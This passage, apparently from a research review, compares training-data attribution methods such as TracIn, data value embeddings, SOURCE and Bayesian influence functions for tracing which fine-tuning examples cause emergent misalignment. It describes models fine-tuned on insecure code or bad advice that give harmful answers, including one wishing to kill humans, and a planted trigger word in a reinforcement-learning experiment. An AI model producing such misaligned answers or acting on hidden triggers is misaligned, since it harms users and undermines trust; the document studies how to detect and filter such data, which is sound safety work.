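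With a step size of 0.01, a displacement in a direction with curvature 10 shrinks by a tenth each step, and about 0.5% remains after 50 steps. If the curvature is −10, the displacement grows by a tenth each step and is 117 times as large after 50 steps. Negative curvature means the slope gets steeper as the weights move downhill, as one would expect at the start of a transition.

In the worked example, TracIn underestimates the effect of one training step and overestimates that of another. If training stops at the middle checkpoint, TracIn estimates that the first step on A lowers the query loss by 0.02 times the step size, and the first step on B by 0.24 times the step size. The unrolled formula gives 0.27 for A and 0.01 for B. A's first step has 11 times the effect TracIn estimates because it slightly increases a and b, which speeds up all of A's later steps. B's first step has less than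 a twentieth of its estimated effect because later steps on B would have moved c to nearly the same place without it. The base-model dot product equals the TracIn score for the first step of training, so this objection applies to base-model scores too.

If training continues until the query loss is almost zero, skipping any single step barely changes the result, so the unrolled influence of every step is close to zero. TracIn still assigns 0.52 to A and 0.19 to B. I don't think either answer is wrong, because TracIn explains how the query loss fell in the actual run, while the unrolled formula predicts the result of a slightly different run. Filtering data requires the prediction, but for removing many examples at once rather than one at a single step. In data as redundant as the bad advice, removing one example would change almost nothing.

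### Data value embedding

Unrolling takes a lot of computation. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe HyDRA, which estimates leave-one-out influence by unrolling, and report that including the Hessians makes it about 1,000 times slower. The fast version of HyDRA treats the Hessians as zero, which makes its formula nearly the same as TracIn's, except that the query gradient comes from the final model.

Wang and colleagues found a cheaper way to keep the Hessians. Everything in the unrolled formula except the query gradient is independent of the query, so they compute it once for each example and step:

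DVEmb(z) = ηₛ (I − ηₙ₋₁Hₙ₋₁) ⋯ (I − ηₛ₊₁Hₛ₊₁) ∇ℓ(wₛ, z).

This vector is called the data value embedding. The influence on any query is then a single dot product between this embedding and the query's gradient at the final weights.

To avoid handling the Hessians directly, they replace each one with a sum of products of the gradients in that batch. The embeddings can then be computed backwards from the last step. An example's embedding is its own gradient step minus a correction for every later example, and the correction is larger when the two gradients are more similar. In Wang and colleagues' example, an early document about quantum computing loses influence on the final model if many similar documents follow, but keeps most of it if only a few do.

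In one test, single examples were removed from a set of handwritten digits, and a small network was retrained with everything else unchanged. The embedding's predictions had a high rank correlation with the actual changes, while the predictions from influence functions had a very weak one. On a language model with 410 million parameters, computing the embeddings was more than 15 times faster than the most efficient implementation of influence functions. This speed depends on recording compressed gradients for every example during training, so the method can't be applied to a run that kept only a few checkpoints.

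In the paper's best-known experiment, Wang and colleagues trained the same language model on 1% of the Pile, a large text collection, and measured how much each batch influenced the final model per unit of learning rate. Influence was very high briefly at the start, fell to a low level for a long stretch, and then rose gradually until the end. They attribute the early peak to the large gradients at the start of training, which quickly shrink. Data from the low stretch has less influence because the model learns the same things from similar data later.

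In an experiment, carefully choosing training batches only during the early and late periods, which together made up less than half of the run, improved the model about as much as doing so throughout. Doing so only in the first 4% of the run gave roughly half of the improvement.

This model's early gradients were probably large because it started from random weights. Fine-tuning starts from a trained model, so we can't conclude that the first few steps of a fine-tuning run matter most. The late rise should carry over better, because the last examples in any run have little data after them to replace their effect. But the rise is per unit of learning rate, and in Paulo and colleagues' runs the falling learning rate would cancel much or all of it.

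The data value embedding can also miss amplification during transitions, because it replaces the Hessian with a matrix that never has negative curvature. At ordinary step sizes, each (I − ηH) term can then shrink a displacement or leave it alone, but can't make it grow. In the worked example, the method would reproduce the decay of B's early steps and miss the amplification of A's. If emergent misalignment begins with a small push that later steps amplify, the method would underestimate the influence of the examples that started it. Wang and colleagues also note that their formula is for plain gradient descent and is only a stand-in for Adam.

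### Approximate unrolling

Bae and colleagues offer a compromise called SOURCE, which needs only a few checkpoints (six in their experiments). It divides training into segments and treats the gradients and the Hessian as constant within each one. Vary and colleagues included SOURCE and TracIn in their 2026 retraining tests. For SOURCE, they used three segments with two checkpoints each.

Holding these quantities constant makes the sum over steps easy. Suppose a segment has K steps with step size η, and z has gradient g. Adding up the effect of training on z at each step gives a geometric series:

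η [I + (I − ηH) + (I − ηH)² + … + (I − ηH)ᴷ⁻¹] g = [I − (I − ηH)ᴷ] H⁻¹ g.

In a nearly flat direction this is close to ηKg, so the segment contributes a plain dot product, as in TracIn. In a steeply curved direction, (I − ηH)ᴷ is almost zero and the result is close to H⁻¹g, as in influence functions. With 100 steps of size 0.01, the multiplier on g is 0.995 for a curvature of 0.01 and 0.02 for a curvature of 50. SOURCE can therefore handle a run that has converged in some directions but not others, as most fine-tuning runs probably have.

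Bae and colleagues report that SOURCE predicts the results of retraining better than earlier methods, particularly for models that haven't converged or were trained in several stages. For emergent misalignment, the main worry is its assumption that gradients are constant within each segment. That assumption would fail in a segment that contained a whole transition, so the segment boundaries have to fall around the transition, which again requires knowing where it is. SOURCE also approximates its Hessians with EK-FAC, which excludes negative curvature, so SOURCE can't represent amplification within a segment either.

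### Several checkpoints against one

Isonuma and Titov directly compared TracIn with the dot product at the last checkpoint. They pretrained a language model with 125 million parameters on eight text collections, then retrained it eight times, leaving out one collection each time. They computed TracIn from checkpoints taken every 10,000 steps in a run of 40,000. The table gives the correlation between estimated and actual influence on three kinds of unwanted text.

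| Test text | Collection sizes | Last checkpoint | TracIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic language | Equal | −0.12 | 0.21 |
| Gender bias | Equal | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| False answers | Equal | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| Toxic language | Unequal | −0.25 | −0.19 |
| Gender bias | Unequal | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| False answers | Unequal | −0.52 | 0.08 |

TracIn did better in four of the six comparisons, but it was clearly worse on gender bias, and its correlation exceeded 0.21 only once. Eight collections are too few for reliable correlations, and the test compares whole collections, not individual examples. The results suggest that adding checkpoints often helps but doesn't guarantee a good score.

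They also fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on mixtures of four small tasks, two related to the test task and two unrelated. TracIn ranked both related tasks above both unrelated ones in each of two mixtures, while the last-checkpoint dot product did so in only one. Neither method ranked the most influential task first.

The name "TracIn" often refers to a score from a single checkpoint. Isonuma and Titov note that researchers often use only the last checkpoint to save computation. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025), for example, reports results for a "TracIn" baseline that its appendix defines as TracInCP with only the final checkpoint. A poor result for such a baseline is weak evidence against scores summed over checkpoints.

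### No test on emergent misalignment yet

No published study seems to have applied a score summed over checkpoints to emergent misalignment. Reddy and colleagues describe their scoring rule as in the spirit of TracIn, but on insecure code they computed it only before and after fine-tuning. Paulo and colleagues also compare their gradient similarity to TracIn, but say they chose the last checkpoint instead of averaging along training. Kowal and colleagues rank examples by influence and retrain to check the ranking, using insecure code among other datasets, but they aim to find out whether interpretability methods can improve the scores.

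The closest test comes from reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own answers. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to reply with "QZXBT" when a prompt contained the made-up word "frobnitz". A short round of ordinary fine-tuning introduced the behaviour, and then some of the answers containing "QZXBT" earned a bonus during the first 200 of 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. In a closely matched earlier setup, removing the answers that had earned a bonus and retraining weakened the behaviour, while removing the same number of other answers had no effect. It was therefore known which answers an attribution method should identify.

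TracInCP identified the planted causes about as well as ranking answers by gradient size alone, with no query. Between 39% and 41% of TracInCP's top-ranked answers were planted causes, compared with 39% to 42% for gradient size and about 9% by chance. Nautiyal traces this to the training algorithm, which learns only from groups of answers that earn different rewards. The planted bonus created such differences, and therefore large gradients. When the comparison included only steps at which the model had learned something, every method was close to chance. This was largely unavoidable, because all the answers in a step shared one gradient.

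Supervised fine-tuning on bad examples has a related problem instead. Hammoudeh and Lowd warn that examples with a high loss have large gradients and can seem influential for every query. In a sum over checkpoints, the checkpoints with the largest gradients also dominate. To correct for this, they use cosine similarity at each checkpoint before summing. An experiment on emergent misalignment should include that version and a control that ranks examples by gradient size alone.

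Paulo and colleagues' runs are short, so trying this on them would take little compute, but evenly spaced checkpoints would probably be a poor choice. If misalignment sets in within about 19 steps, as their 5% result suggests, even the first of ten evenly spaced checkpoints would come after the onset.

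## The case that influence changes between stages of training

Adding up influence over checkpoints still gives each example a single score. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) argue that one score isn't enough, because neural networks learn in stages and an example can help at one stage and do harm at the next. For instance, data that helps a model learn the category "dog" early in training may later make it harder to tell a poodle from a terrier. They propose "stagewise" attribution, which tracks an example's influence throughout training to show when it mattered as well as how much.

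If influence on emergent misalignment changes between stages of training, a score from one checkpoint is valid only for that checkpoint's stage. So far, the evidence for such changes comes from small networks trained from scratch.

### Why singular learning theory predicts stages

Lee and colleagues start from an idealised Bayesian learner, which has a probability distribution over all possible weights instead of a single set of weights. This distribution, called the posterior, gives higher probability to weights that fit the data well. In a simple statistical model, such as a straight line fitted to points, one set of weights fits best and the loss rises in every direction away from it. As data is added, the posterior narrows steadily around that point, without sudden changes.

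In a neural network, many settings of the weights compute the same function, so the loss is flat in some directions. A flatter solution takes up more of the space of possible weights. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for such models, measures flatness with the learning coefficient, λ. A smaller λ means a flatter and simpler solution. In the best-behaved cases, λ is half the number of parameters that the solution effectively uses.

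After n training examples, the log-probability of the region around a solution with average loss L is, apart from smaller terms and a constant that all solutions share,

−(nL + λ log n).

The penalty for a high loss grows in proportion to n, the number of examples, while the penalty for complexity grows only with log n. A simple solution with a higher loss can therefore be more probable than a complex one at first and less probable later, even though neither solution changes. Suppose the complex solution has an average loss 0.01 lower and a λ that is 5 higher. After 3,000 examples, its loss penalty is 30 lower but its complexity penalty is 40 higher, so the simple solution is over 20,000 times as probable. After 5,000 examples, the differences are 50 and about 43, so the complex solution is over 1,500 times as probable. The two are equally probable at about 4,200 examples.

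This switch is a phase transition, and the region around each solution is a phase. The argument is about Bayesian learners, but real networks learn by gradient descent. Hoogland, who co-wrote the paper, concedes in *Jesse Hoogland's Shortform* that the theory of stochastic optimisation isn't yet developed enough to cover this case. The Bayesian argument is therefore a reason to look for stages in real training, but only experiments can show that they occur.

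### The Bayesian influence function

Classical influence functions estimate how far one set of weights would move, and without damping they are undefined where the loss is perfectly flat. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates how the average query loss over the whole posterior would change.

Give each training example i a weight βᵢ, normally 1, and let π(w) be the probability of the weights w before any data. The average query loss is then

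E[q] = ∫ q(w) e^(−Σβᵢℓᵢ(w)) π(w) dw ÷ ∫ e^(−Σβᵢℓᵢ(w)) π(w) dw.

Differentiating with respect to the weight on example z brings down a factor of −ℓ(w, z) in both integrals, and the quotient rule gives

dE[q]/dβ = −(E[qℓ] − E[q]E[ℓ]) = −Cov(ℓ, q).

The Bayesian influence function is the negative of this covariance. The covariance is positive when model weights that give a low loss on the example also tend to give a low query loss. In that case, giving the example more weight lowers the query loss, so a positive covariance means the same as a positive score in the earlier methods.

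The formula uses only the covariance of the two losses, so it doesn't require a Hessian. It also doesn't require the weights to be at a minimum. When the minimum is unique and there is plenty of data, the posterior is approximately normal, with the inverse Hessian as its covariance matrix. The covariance of the two losses is then approximately ∇q · H⁻¹∇ℓ, which is the classical formula.

Averaging over every possible set of weights is infeasible, so Kreer and colleagues sample weights near one checkpoint. They take small gradient steps on the training loss, add random noise to each, and include a penalty that pulls the weights back towards the checkpoint. After each step they record the loss on every example and query, then compute the covariances from these losses. This works at any checkpoint, even one from before the model has seen the examples. Lee and colleagues explain that in that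 case the result measures the effect of introducing an example rather than giving more weight to one already in use.

The method predicted the results of retraining about as well as EK-FAC on a small image classifier, but did worse than EK-FAC on a language model, which is closer to the setting of emergent misalignment. When Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M, which has 14 million parameters, on Wikipedia text, the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes was 0.110, compared with 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for gradient similarity. The 0.110 was the best result from a wide search over sampling settings. The researchers attribute the low correlation to the difficulty of sampling from language models.

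The two methods can also give opposite signs for the same influence at the same checkpoint. When the query was a photo of a lemon, photos of oranges were helpful according to the Bayesian method and harmful according to EK-FAC. Kreer and colleagues suspect both are right, because oranges may help a model recognise fruit in general while making it harder to tell one fruit from another. A change of sign may therefore depend on how broadly a method samples, as well as on the stage of training.

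### Influence during a transition

Suppose the posterior is split between two phases, U and V, with probability 1 − p on U and p on V. As the learner moves from U to V, p rises from 0 to 1. Let a be the average loss on the training example within a phase and b the average query loss. The law of total covariance then gives

Cov(ℓ, q) = (1 − p)C_U + pC_V + p(1 − p)(a_U − a_V)(b_U − b_V).

C_U and C_V are the covariances within each phase, so the first two terms are the within-phase part. The last term is the between-phase part, which exists because both losses change when the weights switch phase.

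The factor p(1 − p) comes from measuring each loss against its overall average, which for the training example is (1 − p)a_U + pa_V. The example's loss differs from this average by p(a_U − a_V) in phase U and by −(1 − p)(a_U − a_V) in phase V. The query loss follows the same pattern. Multiplying the two deviations in each phase, weighting by the phase's probability, and adding the results gives (1 − p)p² + p(1 − p)² = p(1 − p) times the product of the two losses' differences between phases.

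Suppose the loss on the training example falls from 2 in phase U to 1 in phase V, and the query loss falls from 1.5 to 1. The product of the differences is 0.5. Suppose the covariance is −0.05 within each phase, so the training example is slightly harmful in both.

| p | Within-phase part | Between-phase part | Total covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |
| 0.1 | −0.05 | 0.045 | −0.005 |
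| 0.5 | −0.05 | 0.125 | 0.075 |
| 0.9 | −0.05 | 0.045 | −0.005 |
| 1 | −0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |

The between-phase part peaks at p = 0.5, where p(1 − p) = 0.25. This peak is large enough to make the example helpful in the middle of the transition, although the example is harmful before and after. Someone who measured influence only before and after the transition would find perfect agreement and miss the change. Influence can also change sign permanently if C_U and C_V have opposite signs.

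The peak is highest for the examples whose loss differs most between the phases, so it could be used to identify the data most closely tied to a transition. If misalignment were a switch to a phase that lowers the loss on both insecure code and harmful answers, each insecure-code example should show a peak whose height depends on how much the switch lowered that example's loss.

A real run, however, has only one set of weights at a time, so it is in only one phase at a time. The sampling method can detect the between-phase part of the influence only if both phases are close enough to the checkpoint for the samples to reach them. Otherwise it measures influence within a single phase, and the peak may not appear.

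### The hierarchy of animals and plants

Lee and colleagues tested these predictions on a network simple enough to analyse exactly. Its data, from earlier work by Saxe and colleagues, describe eight living things, including a dog, a cat, a sparrow and a pine, using 15 features that reflect how they are related. The network has two linear layers with 50 hidden units between them. It starts with weights close to zero and trains on all eight items at once for 10,000 epochs.

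It learns to separate animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats. The output depends on the product of the two layers, so each distinction starts slowly, speeds up and levels off, much like the product ab in the earlier three-weight example. The strength g of a distinction at time t is

g(t) = s e^(2st/τ) ÷ (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/g₀),

where s is its final strength, g₀ its starting strength and τ a constant that sets the timescale. Broad distinctions account for more of the data and have a larger s. If g₀ is 0.001, a distinction with s = 2 is half learned at 1.9τ and one with s = 1 at 3.5τ. The first is about 90% learned by the time the second reaches 10%, so the two form fairly separate stages.

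While the network is separating animals from plants, giving "dog" more weight lowers the loss on "sparrow" and raises it on "pine". Once the network starts separating mammals from birds, giving "dog" more weight raises the loss on "sparrow", because the network now has to treat them differently. The influence peaks when the network's representations of the two groups begin to diverge.

To check this, Lee and colleagues retrained the network without "dog" and compared the loss on the other items throughout training. The differences rose, fell and changed sign in much the same pattern as the Bayesian influence function. They had chosen the sampling settings that best matched the retraining results, which makes the agreement weaker evidence. But they also derived the influence from the network's equations, without any sampling, and found the same pattern.

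They then removed "dog" for only 100 epochs at a time, starting at different points in training, and added up the change in the loss on "cat" during each removal. The changes were largest when the measured influence was strongest. Removing "dog" around epoch 3,000 did the most damage to the learning of "cat", while removing it around epoch 6,000 helped the most. For "sparrow", which shares only the broader animal category with "dog", the critical period came earlier.

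These removals show an effect on the loss at that point in training, not on the finished model. With enough training, this network would learn "sparrow" almost perfectly with or without "dog", so the final influence of "dog" would be close to zero. The changes of sign show when "dog" speeds up or slows down the learning of another item. These differences in speed would affect the finished model only if training stopped before the network had learned everything, as may well happen in a short fine-tuning run.

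### Induction and brackets in language models

For a more realistic case, Lee and colleagues used checkpoints of Pythia-14M, which was trained on the Pile. They grouped tokens (words or pieces of words) by their role in the text. The groups included opening and closing delimiters, such as brackets, and induction patterns, in which a pair of tokens recurs. After one mention of "Harry Potter", for example, a model can predict "Potter" the next time it sees "Harry". They then measured how strongly the losses on different groups varied together at each checkpoint.

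The influence of induction tokens on one another began to strengthen around step 128, grew until about step 30,000 and then declined. Tigges and colleagues had already found that Pythia models begin learning induction around step 128 and perform it best around step 30,000. Opening and closing delimiters followed the dog-and-sparrow pattern: they helped each other very early in training, but this soon reversed as the model learned to tell them apart.

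The released checkpoints were too far apart to show exactly how induction developed, so Lee and colleagues trained their own copy of the model and saved it every 100 steps. They tested it on random sequences whose second half repeated the first. The influence between the repeated halves of different sequences rose sharply as the model formed induction heads, the components that do this kind of copying. However, the heads' scores began to rise slightly before the influence did, so the influence did not give early warning that the heads were forming.

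The strongest evidence comes from an intervention on a model with 3 million parameters. Lee and colleagues quadrupled the weight on induction tokens for 500 steps, starting at step 0, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 or 5,000 in separate runs. Without any intervention, induction heads formed at about step 7,000. Extra weight from step 4,000 or 5,000 made them form sooner, as early as step 5,000. Starting at step 2,000 had little effect on when they formed, and starting earlier delayed them or prevented stable ones from forming. **The same kind of data, with the same extra weight, helped or hindered depending on when the model received it.**

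All these runs had the same initial weights and data order, which isolates the effect of timing but leaves open whether the helpful and harmful periods would occur at the same points in training with a different random seed. Wang and colleagues' pretraining experiment is independent evidence that timing matters, though it concerned the strength of a batch's influence on the final model, not a change in its sign.

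### Wrong signs and cancelled effects

If an example helps at first but harms later, and the later stage matters more, its base-model score would have the wrong sign. This error is more serious than the one in the three-weight example, where the score was merely too small for the example that mattered most, because a filter using the wrong sign might remove examples that hold misalignment back. A final-checkpoint score can instead have the wrong sign for the early part of the run.

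The influence of the lowest-scoring examples in Paulo and colleagues' bad-advice experiments may have changed during training. These examples misaligned the model when it was trained on them alone, but seemed to reduce misalignment when they were part of the full dataset. Perhaps mildly bad advice makes an aligned model more misaligned but a strongly misaligned one less so. The examples would then have a positive score at the base model and a negative score at the final checkpoint, and both scores would be correct for their stage. This wouldn't require a phase transition, since the model could gradually become worse than the mild advice it was learning from. Gradients from the last checkpoint alone can't show whether the sign changed.

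Summing scores across checkpoints creates a different problem because opposite effects can cancel. Suppose one example lowers the query loss by 0.30 in the first stage and raises it by 0.28 in the second, while another lowers it by 0.01 in each. Both lower the loss by 0.02 in total, although the first had a large effect in each stage and the second had little effect in either. Lee and colleagues accept that such a total may still accurately measure an example's overall effect, but they object that it obscures the example's role in particular stages.

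How much this matters depends on what the score is for. Someone filtering data for an identical run mainly needs the overall effect, so a total near zero may be the right answer. But the total would be misleading if the next run stopped after the first stage, or if the aim were to find which examples started the misalignment. TracInCP already computes a separate term for each checkpoint, so keeping those terms as well as their sum would show any change of sign without extra gradient computation.

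The sizes of the terms are harder to compare. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) does not compare influence-function scores from different checkpoints, because each score describes a small change to a different model with different local curvature. Rankings and signs are safer to compare than raw values. Lee and colleagues used correlations instead of covariances for their language-model results, partly because correlations are easier to track over time.

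### From pretraining to a short LoRA run

None of these experiments involves emergent misalignment, and Hoogland describes the paper's examples as "mostly toy". Extending the results to a short LoRA fine-tune is an inference, and there are several reasons to doubt it.

One difference is the starting point. The hierarchy network learns in clear stages partly because both its layers start close to zero. In LoRA, only the matrix B starts at zero, so B receives a useful gradient from the first step and the slow start should be less pronounced. A chat model has also already learned broad categories, such as good and bad advice, that a new network would have to learn in stages.

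Fine-tuning runs are also much shorter than pretraining. Each intervention on induction lasted 500 steps, longer than Paulo and colleagues' entire run of about 369 steps and more than ten times as long as Schreiber and Goldstein's insecure-code runs. A short run could still contain a transition if the model was already close to one, but the pretraining timings can't be used to predict when it would occur.

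LoRA may also keep the relationships between examples more stable. *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared the gradients of clean examples with those of examples on which human annotators disagreed, during fine-tuning of RoBERTa. With rank-4 LoRA, the cosine similarity between the two groups' gradients stayed at about 0.80. When all the weights were trainable, it fell from about 0.95 to about 0.25 by the middle of training. The result comes from one run on one classification task, but it suggests that influence might change less under LoRA than in training from scratch.

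However, the LoRA model got worse at the contested examples even though the two groups' gradients still pointed in similar directions, while the fully trained model improved on both groups. The paper suggests that LoRA had too little capacity to fit both. A base-model score could likewise fail to predict what the model finally learns, even if the gradient keeps its direction.

The best reason to expect stages in emergent misalignment is that, in the insecure-code runs, the model learned the coding skill before it became misaligned. To test whether influence changes between these two periods, researchers could give a group of insecure examples extra weight only before misalignment appears, or only after, and compare the final misalignment over several random seeds. They would need to match the total learning rate in the two periods. Otherwise, an example might seem to matter less late in the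 run only because the steps were smaller. If the same examples increased misalignment in one period and reduced it in the other, a single score could not describe their influence.

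## Do scores taken before and after fine-tuning agree?

Computing the same score on the same examples before and after fine-tuning is a simpler test than reweighting data partway through a run. Reddy and colleagues did this with insecure code. The score separated insecure from secure examples much better after fine-tuning in one model, and slightly better in another. Kowal and colleagues also measured at both stages and checked their measurements by retraining, but they used a different method at each stage. Neither study compared how the scores from the two stages rank the bad examples among themselves, so the scores may disagree less than they appear to.

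### Insecure code before and after

Reddy and colleagues used two misaligned models. The first is the version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned on insecure code and released. The second is a reproduction by Menon (2025), who applied the same procedure to Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct. Reddy and colleagues asked each model open questions unrelated to coding, kept only the answers that Claude 5 Opus judged clearly misaligned, and used those answers as the query.

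They then used SimpleLoRIF, the gradient-compression method behind SafeTulu, to score the original 6,000 insecure examples and 6,000 matched secure ones. An example's score is the average similarity between its gradient and the gradients of the harmful answers. They repeated the scoring on each model before its insecure-code training, and also scored the examples on each model using the other model's harmful answers.

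| Model supplying the gradients | Source of the harmful answers | AUC before fine-tuning | AUC after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B | Qwen | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Qwen 32B | Mistral | 0.535 | 0.247 |
| Mistral 24B | Mistral | 0.431 | 0.865 |
| Mistral 24B | Qwen | 0.502 | 0.832 |

Suppose the scores in each group are normally distributed with the same spread, and we remove the higher-scoring half of the 12,000 examples. If the scores come from the fine-tuned Mistral and its own answers, that half would contain about 78% of the insecure examples. If they come from the base Mistral, it would contain about 45%, which is worse than choosing at random. For Qwen, the figures are 57% after fine-tuning and 54% before.

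Reddy and colleagues conclude that the link between insecure code and harmful answers does not emerge in gradient space until the model has become misaligned. This fits Mistral better than Qwen. With 6,000 examples in each group, the standard error of a chance-level AUC is only about 0.005, so Qwen's 0.552 is roughly ten standard errors above chance. A weak link therefore seems to have existed in Qwen before fine-tuning. Mistral's 0.431 is also far from chance, but in the wrong direction. (This calculation ignores the uncertainty from using a small set of harmful answers, which could be much larger.)

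They also computed the AUC on five sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, none of them fine-tuned on insecure code. It rose from 0.507 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.549 at 3 billion, 0.573 at 7 billion and 0.590 at 14 billion, then fell to 0.552 at 32 billion. The AUC of the 14-billion base model was almost as high as that of the fine-tuned 32-billion model. Only the smallest model was close to chance, so it is too strong to say that this family shows no link before fine-tuning.

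The SafeTulu filter also used gradients from before fine-tuning, so its success might seem to contradict the main result. Reddy and colleagues explain the difference by saying that insecure code has a less direct link to harmful answers. This is plausible, but they also evaluated the two scores differently. They tested the SafeTulu score by retraining and didn't report an AUC for it, while the AUC was all they reported for insecure code.

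### Swapping the harmful answers

The fine-tuned Mistral separated the code almost as well with Qwen's harmful answers as with its own, but the fine-tuned Qwen's AUC fell from 0.604 to 0.247 with Mistral's answers. Reddy and colleagues take this as evidence that a model's gradients do not always transfer to another model's responses.

However, an AUC of 0.247 means the score separates the two groups well but ranks them in the wrong order. Reversing the ranking would give 0.753, which is higher than the AUC with Qwen's own answers. The fine-tuned Qwen's gradients therefore contained plenty of information about which code was insecure, but in those gradients secure code resembled Mistral's harmful answers more than insecure code did.

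For Qwen, changing the answers shifted the AUC about seven times as much as fine-tuning did, but for Mistral, fine-tuning had a much larger effect than changing the answers. A before-and-after difference measured with one set of answers may therefore depend heavily on the choice of answers.

The one-sided query may be part of the cause. It includes harmful answers but subtracts no aligned ones, so it also picks up length, tone and any other features the harmful answers share with one kind of code. He et al. had the same problem with harmless-looking data, where their one-sided score ranked examples backwards until they subtracted a safe term. Nobody seems to have repeated the insecure-code test with a two-sided query.

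### Fitted and unfitted examples

The fine-tuned models had trained on the insecure examples but not on the secure ones, so after fine-tuning the two sets of examples differ in familiarity as well as security. Part of the rise in AUC could come from familiarity, but Reddy and colleagues do not test whether it does.

Familiarity matters because it changes the size of gradients. If a model gives the correct next word probability p, the gradient of the usual loss, −log p, is −∇p/p. The gradient of the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)], is −∇p/[p(1 − p)]. The first is the second multiplied by 1 − p. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* that this factor shrinks the gradient towards zero as the model becomes confident, even on the words that express what an attribution method is meant to detect. If training raises p from 0.5 to 0.95,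 the factor falls from 0.5 to 0.05.

To test how much this matters, they fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught the model each fact. In one hard case, a plain gradient dot product recovered only 1% of the right documents. Replacing the loss with the negative log-odds raised this to 35%. Making that change and keeping only the ten highest-scoring words of each document raised it to 100%.

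Shrinking gradients can also separate insecure from secure examples for reasons unrelated to harm. Suppose all code has a similarity of −0.02 to the harmful answers because code is unlike conversation. If training halves only the insecure examples' gradients, their similarity becomes −0.01 and they all outrank the secure ones, giving an AUC of 1. If the shared similarity were +0.02 instead, the same shrinkage would give an AUC of 0. Shrinkage could therefore explain a very low AUC, such as Qwen's 0.247, as easily as a high one. Cosine similarity would remove the difference in overall gradient size, but Reddy and colleagues define their similarity as a plain dot product and do not mention normalising it in this test.

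Even a real separation may not come from the insecure examples. Suppose one word decides whether a program is secure, and the model writes the insecure version with probability p. A training step on an insecure example raises the log-odds of the insecure version in proportion to 1 − p, and a step on a secure example lowers them in proportion to p.

| | Push from an insecure example | Push from a secure example | Gap |
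|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning (p = 0.1) | +0.9 | −0.1 | 1 |
| After fine-tuning (p = 0.9) | +0.1 | −0.9 | 1 |

The gap in scores between insecure and secure examples is the same before and after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, it arises mostly because training on the insecure examples would make the model misaligned, but afterwards it arises mostly because training on the secure examples would reverse that misalignment. A high AUC on the fine-tuned Mistral could therefore mean that training on secure code would make the model better behaved again. That would be a real link between secure code and alignment, but it would reveal little about which insecure examples caused the misalignment.

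Comparing the scores with the fine-tuned model's loss, which takes little compute, would help to show how much familiarity contributes. The loss might separate the two groups without any query, since the model was trained on only one of them. *Traceprop* (2026) reports a similar problem in detecting planted backdoors and mislabelled examples. In both tasks, gradient attribution beat chance and the loss but did no better than a baseline that needed no gradient projection.

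Training on half of the insecure examples and scoring the other half would be a better control, because the model would not have seen any of the scored examples. One could also fine-tune Mistral on the secure code. If examples score higher because the model was trained on them, regardless of their content, the secure code should then score higher than the insecure code, even though the model is not misaligned.

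In *TAME*, Masud and Parvez (2026) score each word of a training answer by how much fine-tuning raised its likelihood. They then fine-tuned fresh models with the highest-scoring words left out of the loss. Misalignment fell 23-fold in Llama and 36-fold in Qwen, whereas leaving out an equal number of random words did not change it. The words whose likelihood rises most can therefore contribute heavily to misalignment, but computing this score also requires a finished fine-tuning run.

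### Answers the base model would not give

The harmful answers create a second difference between the stages, because they come from the misaligned model and so are typical of the model after fine-tuning but very untypical of it before. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, measured this on the same family of Qwen models, using an answer in which the model wishes it could kill humans who threaten it. The chat model gave the answer less and less probability as the answer became more unethical. The misaligned model gave it a much higher probability, close to that of the pretrained-only model.

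The factor 1 − p is near its maximum for such surprising words on the base model, so they dominate the query gradient, and the base-model score may partly measure similarity in style. But unfamiliar wording alone does not ruin a score, since the fine-tuned Mistral reached 0.832 with Qwen's answers. The problem makes the before-and-after comparison less fair, but it is still a real limitation of the method, because anyone who screens data before training faces it too.

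A test on Reddy and colleagues' models could separate the two explanations without new training. A score is the product of a query gradient and an example gradient, and fine-tuning changes both. The same weights exist before and after, so one can multiply a query gradient from one stage by example gradients from the other. If the base model's query gradient worked well with the fine-tuned model's example gradients, the harmful answers would not be the problem. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* similarly compares two versions of a training answer by changing only the example's gradient and keeping the checkpoint, query gradient and curvature fixed.

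### What the base model's gradients do contain

The base model's gradients can differ between sets of code examples, even though the AUCs before fine-tuning are low. Giordani compared the Qwen chat model's gradients on the insecure examples with those on the educational examples, which contain identical answers. The gradients were often similar within a set and often unrelated or opposed between sets.

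Giordani reads this as a sign that the two datasets would train the model in different and possibly opposing directions. The opposite directions are weak evidence of this, because he first subtracted the average of all the gradients. Subtracting it makes the averages of two equal-sized groups point in exactly opposite directions, however similar they were before. The analysis shows that the gradients distinguish the two datasets, but it does not connect that distinction to harmful answers.

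In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf calculated how far the Adam optimiser's first step on each dataset would raise Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's log-probability of a misaligned answer relative to an aligned one. The insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers more than the educational code did in 69% of 75 groups of questions. The difference was consistent but small, at about 7% of the push that the two datasets had in common.

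A harmless chat dataset pushed the model in the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.0233 compared with 0.0192 for the insecure code. A scrambled version of the insecure data reached 0.0316. Cosine similarity could detect the effect of intent when the code was identical, but it ranked harmless chat as more dangerous than insecure code. These results are a reason to doubt that a two-sided query would fix the base-model score.

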